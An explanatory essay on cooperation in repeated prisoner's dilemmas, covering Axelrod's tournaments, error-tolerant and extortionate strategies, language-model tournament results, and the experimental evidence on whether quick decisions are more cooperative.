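In ten-round relationships, opening with cooperation scores higher than defecting even if only one partner in 17 reciprocates. This is a good argument for cooperating by default, but only if the agent stops when its partner defects. When the probability of another round is below 1/2, defecting scores higher no matter how many partners play tit-for-tat.

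These sums illustrate a general result called the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. If players are likely enough to meet again, any pattern of play can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each player more than they could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can secure 1 point per round by always defecting. Players keep to the pattern they have settled on because if one departs from it, the other will defect permanently.

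The folk theorem allows too many outcomes to be useful as advice. With a continuation probability of 0.9, it is an equilibrium for both players to cooperate in every round and earn 3 points each per round. It is also an equilibrium for both to defect in every round and earn 1. In a third equilibrium, one player always cooperates and the other defects every second round, which gives the exploiter an average of 4 points per round and the partner 1.5. The partner accepts this because 1.5 is still better than the 1 point from mutual defection. The theorem doesn't select any of these outcomes, so an agent choosing a rule needs to know which rules other players use.

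### Axelrod's tournaments

*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran to look for a good rule for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For the first, he invited experts to submit programs, received 14 entries, and added a program that chose at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

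Tit-for-tat, the simplest program in the contest, won with an average of 504 points per match. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto had submitted it. Axelrod circulated the results and invited entries for a second contest. He received 62 from six countries, and he randomized the length of the matches so that nobody could plan for the last round. Several entrants tried to improve on tit-for-tat, but it won again.

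Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four traits. It is nice, meaning it never defects first. It also retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the partner cooperates again, and is clear enough for the partner to work out.

Later researchers have questioned how much tit-for-tat's success depended on the contest. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed the first tournament (a different Rapoport entered tit-for-tat). Tit-for-tat can never score more than its partner, because it defects only after the partner has, and it comes last when programs are ranked by matches won. Its lead in total points also owed a lot to a few opponents. Against one weak program, tit-for-tat scored 597 points, while six of the other seven nice programs scored between 158 and 309.

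Rapoport and his co-authors then considered a format in which the 15 programs played in three groups of five and the group winners met in a final. They worked through all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. Tit-for-tat won only 11% of these tournaments and the original runner-up won 30%, but the eight nice programs together won 99.7%. The tournament is therefore better evidence for not defecting first than for tit-for-tat itself.

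Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran a much larger test in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. They drew random groups from a collection of 195 programs and ran about 45,600 tournaments, with and without errors and with fixed or random match lengths. No program did well in all of them. In the tournaments most like Axelrod's first, machine learning had produced ten of the 15 best programs. This contradicts Axelrod's advice not to be too clever, but it fits the argument about small and large worlds. The programs' designers had trained them against a subset of the same collection, which gave them good information about their environment.

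Glynatsi and colleagues recommend being nice when matches are long and free of errors, and retaliating quickly when they are short. In most kinds of tournament, the typical winner cooperated about as often as the average program in that tournament. A cooperation rate that wins against one group of opponents can therefore be too high or too low against another.

### What happens when players slip?

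In Axelrod's tournaments, programs never made a move by mistake. Real agents misread messages, lose packets or press the wrong key. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The partner retaliates in the next round, just as the first player returns to cooperation. The first player then retaliates, and the two continue to take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points per round until another mistake, which may restore cooperation or lead both to defect.

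Over a long match, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four possible outcomes. Each player therefore averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round instead of 3, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins. If slips are rarer, the decline takes longer, but the long-run average is the same.

The mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied two repairs. The first, from 1992, is generous tit-for-tat, which answers cooperation with cooperation but forgives a defection with probability *g*. A partner who defects once gains 2 points and then loses 3 with probability 1 − *g*. In a long relationship, defecting brings no net gain on average as long as 3(1 − *g*) ≥ 2, so the rule can forgive up to one defection in three without inviting exploitation. At that rate, an accidental defection sets off two retaliations on average before cooperation returns.

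Their second repair, from 1993, is win-stay, lose-shift. A player repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and switches after earning 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by mistake, it earns 5 points and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 point, so both switch back to cooperation.

The table gives the average payoff per round in a very long match if every player makes the wrong move 1% of the time.

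| Rule | Against a copy of itself | Against a constant defector | Against a constant cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1.02 | 3.01 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.97 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 0.54 | 3.97 |
| Always cooperate | 2.99 | 0.04 | 2.99 |

Both repairs recover nearly all that tit-for-tat loses to errors, but they do worse against a constant defector. Win-stay, lose-shift also exploits partners who never retaliate. If it defects by mistake and earns 5 points, it keeps defecting, and a constant cooperator ends up with about 1.5 points per round. At these payoffs, a partner who defects once against win-stay, lose-shift gains 2 points and loses 2 in the following round of mutual defection, so the punishment only just cancels the gain, and only if a next round is certain.

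Always cooperating does best against a copy of itself and worst against a defector. An agent that cooperates unconditionally by default needs either cooperative partners or protection from outside the game, such as a reputation system or a binding contract.

In the tournaments of Glynatsi and colleagues, winners often forgave around half of the defections against them when errors occurred, but many winners never forgave in short matches without errors. To choose how much to forgive, an agent must therefore judge how often defections in its environment are accidents.

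### Extortion and generosity

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a simple rule can force a partner to accept an unfair share, which researchers had for decades assumed was impossible. They studied rules that depend only on the last round. Each rule consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. For certain choices of these probabilities, the two players' long-run scores have a fixed linear relationship whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson called such rules zero-determinant strategies, after the algebra in the proof.

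An extortionate strategy fixes the relationship like this:

own score − 1 = χ × (partner's score − 1)

Here 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and χ (chi) is the extortion factor. With a factor of 3, the extortioner scores 3 points above 1 for each point the partner scores above 1. Press and Dyson's example strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting the partner, and 0 after mutual defection. The partner does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.91 points per round and the extortioner 3.73. When χ is 1, the two scores are equal, as happens with tit-for-tat and some other strategies.

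A longer memory doesn't help the extortioner's partner. Press and Dyson proved that against a player who remembers one round, any strategy with a longer memory gets the same result as some strategy that also remembers only one. An agent that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score will drift towards full cooperation and give the extortioner more and more. Its only alternative is to refuse, which lowers both players' scores, and hope that the extortioner relents. Aumann's students were in the same position when they turned down 20 marks rather than accept an unfair split. A language model that always cooperates would be easy to exploit.

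*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports an experiment in which people played against extortionate or generous computer programs. When the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may give in more readily when they know their opponent is a machine, since there is little point in punishing it.

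Extortion does badly once it becomes common. If two players both use an extortion factor of 3, each one's gain above 1 point must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so they earn 1 point each. *The Art of War* cites findings that some zero-determinant strategies did very well in a tournament like Axelrod's but are generally unstable under evolution, where a rule's success against itself becomes crucial. Such strategies did not reach the top ranks in the tournaments of Glynatsi and colleagues.

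The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin showed in 2013 that evolution favours generous strategies instead. These use the payoff for mutual cooperation as the reference point:

3 − own score = χ × (3 − partner's score)

With a factor of 2, the generous player falls a whole point short of 3 if its partner falls half a point short. It never outscores its partner, but two generous players both earn the full 3 points. In a large population where rules spread according to their payoffs, doing well against each other matters more than winning individual matches.

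### Copying whoever did better

*Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) studies imitate-the-best, a rule for two-player games that requires no planning. The imitator compares the payoffs from the last round, copies the opponent's action if the opponent earned more, and otherwise repeats its own. The idea came from an experiment in which people easily outscored every computer opponent except the one that imitated.

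Duersch and his co-authors worked out how badly an opponent could beat this imitation rule. They assumed an opponent that never makes mistakes, knows exactly what the imitator will do, and wants only to get as far ahead as possible. In any symmetric game with two actions, this opponent's total lead can never exceed the largest lead possible in a single round, however long they play. The opponent can build an unlimited lead only in games that contain a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, where it can always choose the action that beats the one the imitator just copied.

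In the prisoner's dilemma, an imitator that starts by cooperating falls 5 points behind when the opponent first defects. It then copies the defection and keeps defecting, because a defector never earns less than its opponent in any round. The opponent can't extend its lead, but both players now earn only 1 point per round. The imitator has acted just as a permanent retaliator would, and it is "unbeatable" only in that no opponent gets far ahead of it. That may matter little to an agent trying to earn points for itself or its user.

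More sophisticated learning has a related problem. In *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, Schipper (2015) considered learning rules that depend on the opponent's moves but not its payoffs, and that lead to equilibrium in every game if everyone uses them. He proved that a player has no incentive to stick to such a rule when the opponent uses it. The player can do better by "teaching" the opponent, or settling on a course of action and letting the opponent adapt. The extortioner does this to a partner that only tries to raise its own score.

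### The other players are the environment

In a repeated dilemma, the environment consists largely of other players' rules, and these can change in response to the agent's own.

In a population where everybody plays tit-for-tat, matches last ten rounds on average, and nobody makes mistakes, each player earns 30 points per match. A newcomer that always cooperates also earns 30, so unconditional cooperators can become more common. A newcomer that always defects earns 14 points against a tit-for-tat player but 50 against an unconditional cooperator. Unconditional cooperators are therefore safe only while enough other players retaliate. Once more than four players in nine cooperate unconditionally, a defector averages more than 30 points per match and defection spreads.

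As defectors take over, they have fewer cooperators to exploit and meet each other more often, scoring 10 points per match. By the earlier table, tit-for-tat then once again does at least as well as defection if just one partner in 17 plays it. A rule's score depends on the mix of rules in the population, so a cooperative default that does well this year may do badly next year without changing.

### Language models in the tournaments

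In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put language models into a changing population of this kind and ran tournaments with the usual payoffs. Most tournaments started with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic programs and two language models. After each of the first four phases, the more successful players gained copies at the expense of the less successful ones. Each model's prompt included the payoffs, the history of the match, the chance that the match would end after each round, and an instruction to maximize its score.

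The table shows the results for the two more advanced models in the main comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Chance of another round | GPT-4o mini: cooperation | Gemini: cooperation | GPT-4o mini: final copies | Gemini: final copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 85% | 3 | 2 |
| 75% | 87% | 77% | 2 | 2 |
| 25% | 96% | 2% | 0 | 16 |

With a 90% or 75% chance of another round, both thresholds for cooperation are met, and both cooperative models remained competitive. At 25%, even permanent retaliation can't sustain cooperation between selfish players. Gemini switched to defection and increased its numbers, while GPT-4o mini cooperated at its highest rate and had died out by the third phase.

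In the longer matches, GPT-4o mini usually retaliated, cooperating only 16% to 19% of the time after a partner had exploited it. But when three matches in four end after the first round, retaliation usually comes too late, and the opening move determines nearly all of the result. In one explanation of its move, the model mentioned the 75% chance that the game would end but still chose to cooperate to "foster trust". Its cooperative default suited long relationships, but it didn't drop that default when the prompt described short ones.

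Gemini won, but by the fourth phase the only other survivors were copies of a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection, so almost every match yielded only 1 point per round. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, with small models that are now well behind the best, so the exact numbers of survivors mean little, but the gap between 2% and 96% cooperation is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

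In a friendlier tournament, Gemini and GPT-4o mini played against Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a program that used probability to guess its opponent's rule, and a program that chose at random. All three language models cooperated more than 92% of the time. Claude was the most forgiving and cooperated in 63% of the rounds after a partner had exploited it, compared with 9% for Gemini. Claude still finished with five copies, compared with six for Gemini and three for GPT-4o mini.

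Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found that language models did about as well as the best of 240 classic programs and shared their habits of starting cooperatively, retaliating and forgiving. The paper's comparison with people is weak evidence because it had ten participants and the paper contradicts itself on whether the models adapted faster or more slowly than people did.

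Newer models can also write a complete strategy in advance. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used three styles of prompt to ask four models for strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They turned their strategies into code. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 agents, in which agents with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, until all 12 had the same attitude.

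Under the plainest prompt, the neutral strategies cooperated with each other in 88% to 100% of rounds, so the models cooperated by default, without being asked to. Starting from equal numbers, cooperative agents took over most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents did in the other two. The aggressive strategies did poorly partly because they earned little when paired with each other. Under the plainest prompt, two aggressive strategies earned between 1 and 2 points each per round, whereas two cooperative ones earned about 3.

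Errors weakened this advantage. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping, aggressive agents took over more often in all 12 combinations and became the most common winners in three. They won even more often when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, taking over in 52% to 77% of the simulations with errors.

Revision helped the aggressive strategies too. Zúñiga Bolívar had the models criticize and rewrite their own strategies, which narrowed the gap between aggressive and cooperative payoffs for all four models. Claude's aggressive strategies earned 61% as much as its cooperative ones before revision and 91% as much after. In populations that began with an aggressive majority and had no errors, aggression's win rate rose from 12% to 59%. Cooperation had therefore done well earlier partly because the models wrote weak aggressive strategies.

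Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested strategies from three recent small models in a public goods game and two other group dilemmas. Simulated users saw how much other people's agents earned and copied the successful ones. In all three games, large groups ended up mostly selfish, with low payoffs. In groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games.

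Copying the best performer has this effect because a player who keeps the endowment always earns more in that round than the contributors in the same group. Contributors also lack the main defence that players have in a pair, which is to stop cooperating with a partner who defects, as tit-for-tat does. A contributor who stops giving to a common pool punishes everyone who shares it.

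## Are people's quick decisions more cooperative, and why might they be?

People mostly deal with relatives, colleagues and neighbours whom they will meet again, so starting with cooperation, as tit-for-tat does, usually serves them well. They may carry this habit into a laboratory game they play once with a stranger. Psychologists have looked for it by making people decide before they have time to calculate.

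Research on this question grew quickly after *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), in which the psychologist David Rand, with Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, reported ten studies using economic games. People who decided faster cooperated more. Li and Shirado later adapted the title for a paper reporting that language models also give less after reasoning.

Rand and his co-authors explain the pattern with the social heuristics hypothesis. Like Aumann, they hold that people form habits that serve them well in daily life and apply these habits in unfamiliar one-shot games, where doing so leaves them worse off. They add that people can check whether a habit applies, and that those who deliberate notice that the game will not be repeated and move towards the selfish choice.

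The hypothesis predicts that people who have found that cooperation goes unrewarded will develop a selfish habit rather than a generous one. It also predicts that deliberation won't change how much people cooperate when cooperating is in their own interest, as in many repeated games. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, extends the idea to any one-shot game, proposing that people's intuitions fit the game's real-life counterpart, which may be repeated and may have somewhat different payoffs.

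### Paying to find out which game it is

Bear and Rand (2016) turned the hypothesis into an evolutionary model, which Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017) restated and extended in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*. Agents meet in pairs and play a repeated game with probability *p*, or a one-shot game otherwise. This *p* is different from the probability that a repeated game continues for another round. An agent that cooperates gives up a payoff of *c* and gives its partner a larger benefit *b*.

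| | One-shot, partner cooperates | One-shot, partner defects | Repeated, partner cooperates | Repeated, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | *b* − *c* | −*c* | *b* − *c* | 0 |
| **Defect** | *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repeated game has payoffs of zero because "cooperate" here means playing tit-for-tat in a very long match. Against a constant defector, a tit-for-tat player loses *c* and the defector gains *b* only once, so both average roughly zero per round.

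An agent doesn't initially know which game it is in. It can act on intuition, which gives the same response in both games, or it can deliberate, which reveals the game but reduces its payoff. The size of that reduction varies between encounters, because sometimes the agent is in a hurry or has other things to think about. In the model, it is equally likely to take any value between 0 and *d*. Each agent has a threshold *T*, the largest reduction it will accept, so it deliberates in a share *T*/*d* of its encounters. Natural selection, or people copying whoever does well, then determines which thresholds and responses spread.

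Consider an agent whose intuition is to cooperate. If it deliberates and discovers a repeated game, it cooperates anyway, so the effort was wasted. If it discovers a one-shot game, it defects and saves *c*, whatever its partner does. One-shot games make up a share 1 − *p* of encounters, so deliberation is worth *c*(1 − *p*) on average, and the agent should pay no more than that:

*T* = *c*(1 − *p*)

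When the agent doesn't deliberate, it has to choose one response for both one-shot and repeated games. Suppose its partners cooperate in repeated games. Cooperating then gains *b* − *c* in the share *p* of encounters that are repeated and loses *c* in the rest. The gains exceed the losses when *p*(*b* − *c*) > *c*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > *c*/*b*. With a benefit *b* of 4 and a cost *c* of 1, intuitive cooperation can therefore be stable when more than a quarter of encounters are repeated.

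But a population of agents that always defect and never deliberate is stable too, for any value of *p*. To decide which of two stable strategies evolution favours, Bear and colleagues imagine a population split equally between them and see which earns more. Working through the payoffs, intuitive cooperators who sometimes deliberate come out ahead when

*p*(*b* − *c*) > 2*T* − *T*²/*d*

The left side is what they gain from each other in repeated games. The term 2*T* is what they would lose in one-shot games if they never deliberated, and *T*²/*d* is how much of that loss deliberation saves, after subtracting the payoff they give up to deliberate. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *d* = 1, the condition holds when *p* is above 0.303. The threshold would be 0.4 if agents could not deliberate, so being able to correct some of their mistakes makes a cooperative habit easier to sustain.

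The table shows the favoured strategy at these payoffs.

| Share of games with a future (*p*) | Intuitive response | Most the agent will pay to deliberate | Cooperation in one-shot games | Cooperation in repeated games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Defect | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | Cooperate | 0.6 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.6 | Cooperate | 0.4 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.9 | Cooperate | 0.1 | 90% | 100% |

Agents in the last row cooperate in nine out of ten one-shot games, although cooperating leaves them worse off each time. They do so because one-shot games are so rare that checking for them is seldom worth the effort.

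Deliberation can only lower cooperation here, since intuitive cooperators use it only to switch to defection and intuitive defectors never use it. An intuitive defector could gain by deliberating if it discovered a repeated game and cooperated, but only if its partner also cooperated. If the partner is also an intuitive defector, it cooperates only when it has deliberated. With *p* = 0.2 and partners who will give up as much as *T* in payoff to deliberate, the expected gain is 0.2 × 3 × *T*, or 0.6*T*. Each agent should therefore give up at most 60% of what its partners would. As everyone adjusts, this limit keeps shrinking until nobody deliberates.

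### Which assumptions does the result need?

In *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017), the economists Stephan Jagau and Matthijs van Veelen found that this downward slide depends on all deliberation costs being equally likely. With other distributions, evolution can also produce agents who defect on impulse but cooperate after deliberating if the game has future rounds. The Tinbergen Institute's announcement of a talk by Jagau, *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam* (2016), mentions hump-shaped distributions such as the normal curve.

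The shape of the cost distribution can determine whether intuitive defectors keep deliberating. Suppose *p* is still 0.2, but costs follow a normal curve with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If partners deliberate whenever the cost is below 0.6, they do so about 98% of the time. An intuitive defector then gains almost 0.59 on average by deliberating, so its own threshold should be nearly as high as theirs. The threshold settles at about 0.58. If all costs were equally likely, with the same mean, it would fall by a quarter at each step until it approached zero. In the population with the normal curve, people under time pressure would cooperate less.

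So the claim that evolution never favours deliberating towards cooperation is too strong. But in Jagau and van Veelen's model, deliberation increases cooperation only in repeated games, where cooperating benefits the cooperator, so their work doesn't contradict the prediction about one-shot games.

That prediction comes from a different assumption, that selection rewards only an agent's own material payoff. Myrseth and Wollbrant, in *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, object that the model leaves no room for altruists. Altruists who discover that a game is one-shot still want to cooperate, so they earn less than agents who defect and die out. Myrseth and Wollbrant regard altruism as a basic fact about humans that any such model must be able to produce. Their objection leaves the derivation intact, but it means the model assumes part of what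 the experiments are supposed to test. If many people care about their partners, thinking longer won't necessarily make them selfish.

Altruism can survive when agents meet the same few neighbours. In *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, Mosleh and Rand (2018) placed 100 simulated agents in networks where each agent played only its neighbours and copied the successful ones. Cooperators formed clusters and mostly met each other. With fewer neighbours, intuitive cooperation took over at lower values of *p*, and agents gave up less of their payoff to deliberate. When the number of neighbours was below *b*/*c*, which is 4 at these payoffs, cooperation took over at every value of *p*, even if every game was one-shot.

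The effect of having few partners also depends on how agents learn. In *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (2023), agents learned from their own payoffs instead of copying neighbours. Intuitive defection still prevailed at low values of *p* and intuitive cooperation at high ones. But having few partners made it harder for intuitive cooperation to take hold, the opposite of what Mosleh and Rand found.

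Bear and colleagues themselves relaxed two further assumptions. One was that intuition cannot tell the games apart. People's intuitions respond to cues, such as whether a stranger has a local accent. If a cue correctly identifies the game 75% of the time, evolution can favour agents whose intuition follows the cue at moderate values of *p*. Deliberation sometimes makes these agents more cooperative, by correcting a mistaken impulse to defect in a repeated game.

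At high values of *p*, the favoured agents ignore the cue, even though they would lose no points by reading it. Suppose 60% of games are repeated and the cue indicates a one-shot game. There is then a two-thirds chance that the game is one-shot. With a partner who would cooperate in a repeated game, defecting saves 1 point two times in three and forfeits 3 points one time in three. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff, although the agent is probably in a one-shot game. Bear and colleagues conclude that a simple intuition can be an adaptation in itself, and not just the result of limited brainpower.

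The other assumption was that deliberation always identifies the game correctly. If it is right only 90% of the time, a deliberating agent will sometimes mistake a lasting relationship for a single meeting and ruin it. At the same payoffs, once more than three-quarters of games are repeated, the harm from these errors outweighs the gain from deliberating in one-shot games, so agents do best by never deliberating, even when it takes no effort.

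Agents may also have ways to learn about their situation that take less effort. Tinbergen Institute's announcement describes "waiting" equilibria, in which players don't spend effort finding out whether a game will continue, but wait to see. It also describes players who can see whether their partner deliberates, and who may therefore choose not to deliberate themselves. In *Assortativity in cognition*, simulated agents learned to cooperate more by intuition when deliberators tended to meet other deliberators. An agent acting on intuition then meets fewer partners who have worked out that they should defect.

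### Ten seconds to decide

Researchers most often test the hypothesis by setting a deadline. In one of the 2012 experiments, college students played the same four-player public goods game that Li and Shirado later gave to language models, except that the students could contribute any part of their money. Half the students had to decide within ten seconds, and the others had to wait at least ten seconds.

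About half of the students under time pressure missed the deadline, and Rand, Greene and Nowak left them out of the analysis. Among those who kept to the time limits, the hurried students gave 15.3 percentage points more of their money than the delayed students. When other researchers included everyone, the hurried group gave 49.4% and the delayed group 40.8%, a difference of 8.6 points that was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

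Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories across 12 countries, with 3,596 participants. Rand supplied the original materials and advised on the design. Each laboratory registered its plans before collecting data. Participants had 4 dollars or the local equivalent, and an on-screen timer counted down from ten or up from zero.

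When everyone was included, hurried participants gave 0.37 percentage points less than delayed ones (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 1.9). But only 34% of the hurried group had met the deadline. When Bouwmeester and colleagues included only people who followed the timing instructions, the hurried group gave 10.4 percentage points more. They compared both results with Rand's 2016 meta-analysis, whose figures for time-pressure studies are in the table.

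| Evidence | Hurried minus delayed, everyone | Hurried minus delayed, only those who kept to the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, 2012 | 8.6 points | 15.3 points |
| 21 laboratories, 2017 | −0.4 points | 10.4 points |
| Rand's time-pressure studies, 2016 | 1.3 points | 4.3 points |

Excluding people can create a gap like the one in the right-hand column, which appears to support the hypothesis, even when the deadline has no effect. Suppose a third of people are naturally quick and give 70% of their money, while the rest are slower and give 55%. Random assignment puts the same mixture into both groups, so each averages 60%. If the researchers drop everyone who missed the ten-second deadline, only the quick people remain in the hurried group. It then averages 70%, against 60% for the delayed group, although nobody changed how much they gave.

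At a Danish laboratory in the replication, excluding participants who broke the time limits reversed the result. Among all participants, those who were hurried gave 53.5% on average and those who were delayed gave 61%. After the exclusions, the averages were 73.3% and 60%. Only 42 of the 107 hurried participants remained, and they were far more generous than the hurried group as a whole.

Keeping everyone in the analysis also has a drawback: people who never felt the pressure dilute any real effect. But dilution can't explain the whole result. If the deadline had raised giving by 10 points among the third who met it and had not affected the others, the hurried group's average would have risen by about 3.4 points, which is outside the confidence interval. A 10-point effect among those who met the deadline would fit the data only if the deadline also made those who missed it less generous.

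### Experiments in which people met the deadline

Time pressure is a better test when nearly everyone responds in time. Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, gave participants an incentive to keep to the time limits. In their first study, 94% of the hurried group answered within ten seconds. Hurried participants contributed 6.31 of their 10 tokens on average and those made to wait contributed 6.43, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

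A second study cut the deadline to five seconds, and contributions were slightly lower under pressure, at 6.20 tokens compared with 6.50. The 3,653 participants across the two studies each played one of two versions of the same dilemma. In the giving version, they could add their own tokens to the pool, and in the taking version, they could withdraw tokens already in it. The five-second deadline reduced cooperation in the taking version but had no effect on average contributions in the giving version.

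One result did favour the social heuristics hypothesis. In the giving version of the second study, 0.8% of hurried participants contributed nothing, compared with 4.8% of delayed ones. Isler and colleagues had not planned this comparison and describe the evidence as limited. More broadly, they suggest that intuition may favour cooperation in some situations and selfishness in others. Leaving a shared pool alone requires people to resist temptation, and they may need a moment to do so.

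Other experiments have had mixed results. Mosleh and Rand cite a preregistered study that also solved the problem of missed deadlines and found more cooperation under time pressure. But in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, extreme time pressure and mental exhaustion made people more selfish. The paper suggests that cooperation follows an inverted U, first rising and then falling as people think more. People would need a little thought to recognize that a strange game resembles a familiar one, and would cooperate because of that resemblance, but with further thought they would notice the difference. This would reconcile some of the findings, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because almost any result could fall on one side of the peak or the other. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma game* reports another result against intuitive cooperation,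 from a game in which players could also punish each other.

Researchers have also compared people who decide quickly with people who decide slowly, without imposing deadlines, as Rand, Greene and Nowak did in 2012. This doesn't isolate intuition, because someone may answer quickly when they strongly prefer one option and feel no conflict, however carefully they reasoned. Gallotti and Grujić (2019), in *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*, warn that average decision times can mislead for this kind of reason. They fitted a model in which a player gathers evidence for each option until one reaches a threshold. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, they found an initial bias towards cooperation that gave way to deliberation as play went on.

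### Adding up the studies

*Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, Rand's 2016 meta-analysis, pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants. The studies promoted intuition by setting deadlines, giving people a distracting second task, tiring them out beforehand, or encouraging them to trust their intuition. In the 51 studies where defection always paid more, promoting intuition raised cooperation by about 6 percentage points. Rand found no such effect in games where cooperation could pay, as the hypothesis predicts. A later meta-analysis of 91 experiments, *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, found a smaller difference of 3.1 points when it counted everyone assigned to each condition.

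Another meta-analysis, from 2020, found an average increase in cooperation of 2.2 percentage points across some 80 experiments. Most of that came from six experiments, with 7% of the data, in which researchers told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. Those six raised cooperation by about 15 points. Without them, the average increase was 1 point and not statistically significant. In preregistered studies alone, it was 0.8 points.

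The emotion experiments may well have changed behaviour, but it's unclear whether they did it by removing deliberation. An instruction to follow your heart can arouse sympathy for the other players, or hint that the experimenter hopes for generosity. The social heuristics hypothesis doesn't explain why this method would work so much better than a deadline or a distracting task. If the true effect is about 1 point, a single study would need more than 50,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting it, so most of the small studies on either side provide little evidence.

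The effect also does not appear in related experiments where one person decides how much to give to another. *Altruism, fast and slow?* pooled 22 such studies with more than 12,000 participants and found an average effect very close to zero.

### Do people know that defecting pays?

Deliberation can lead people to the selfish option only if they work out which option that is, and many participants don't. Isler and colleagues paid people for correctly naming the choice that would earn them the most, and only 44% did so in the giving version of the game, compared with 62% in the taking version. Someone who contributes because they think contributing earns them the most has misread the rules, rather than acted on a cooperative habit or concern for others. Having another 20 seconds to think may not correct that mistake.

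Misunderstanding could therefore hide a real effect of intuition, and so could experience. Rand and colleagues argued in 2014 that people who have taken part in many one-shot experiments learn that their everyday habits lose money there, and stop following them. Both explanations are reasonable, and both can be checked against the 21-laboratory replication. Among people who had understood the game, hurried participants gave 0.6 points less than delayed ones. Among people who had never played anything like it, they gave 2.2 points less. Bouwmeester and colleagues did find a 12-point difference in the expected direction among the 792 people who passed both tests and kept to the time limits, but that comparison reintroduces the selection problem.

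### What remains of the hypothesis

The evidence does not suggest that people are generally much more generous when they decide quickly. A small effect is possible, perhaps 1 to 3 points, and it may vary across situations.

Bear and Rand's model may still be sound, because it doesn't predict the same effect for everybody. People should defect with or without a deadline if few dealings in their environment have a future, and cooperate with or without one if nearly all do and their judgement of the situation is imperfect. The predicted effect is largest between these extremes, so an average across 21 student populations could easily be small. This flexibility also makes the model harder to refute. A fair test would have to measure *p* for different groups of people, then check whether the effect of a deadline varies with *p* as the model predicts.

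The model is less accurate about what people do after deliberating. Its deliberating agents always defect in one-shot games. In the replication, the delayed participants typically took 20 to 35 seconds to decide, yet in every laboratory they gave about half their money or more on average. Misunderstanding accounts for some of this giving, but Isler and colleagues attribute most of it to strong reciprocity, a willingness to cooperate at a personal cost as long as one expects others to do the same. They found that people's stated preferences, combined with their beliefs about other players, predicted the level of cooperation well. If they are right, people who cooperate in one-shot games are often acting on a preference rather than making an error.

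Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko note that experimental subjects sometimes cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but also sometimes cooperate too little in repeated ones where the continuation probability is high enough to support cooperation. Applying one habit to both kinds of game could explain the mistake in one-shot games, but not the one in repeated games, because the model's intuitive cooperators never defect in a repeated game.

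The model still gives conditions under which a cooperative default makes sense for an agent that seeks only its own payoff, whether or not people meet those conditions. One of them is the cost of deliberation. If that cost never exceeds 0.2 and the cost of cooperating is still 1, the agent does best to deliberate in every encounter, and so has no use for a default, unless the partner will return in more than 80% of games. A low cost of deliberation removes the need for a default only if deliberation reliably reveals whether the partner will return.

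## Does step-by-step reasoning make language models cooperate less?

Experimenters can only crudely control how long people think, and many of the people they hurry miss the deadline. They have far more control over a language model's reasoning, because they can ask the model to write a set number of steps before it answers, or switch a reasoning mode on and off. Li and Shirado used both methods in 2025 and found that reasoning made models less cooperative. The models they tested are now several generations old, and newer ones don't all follow this pattern.

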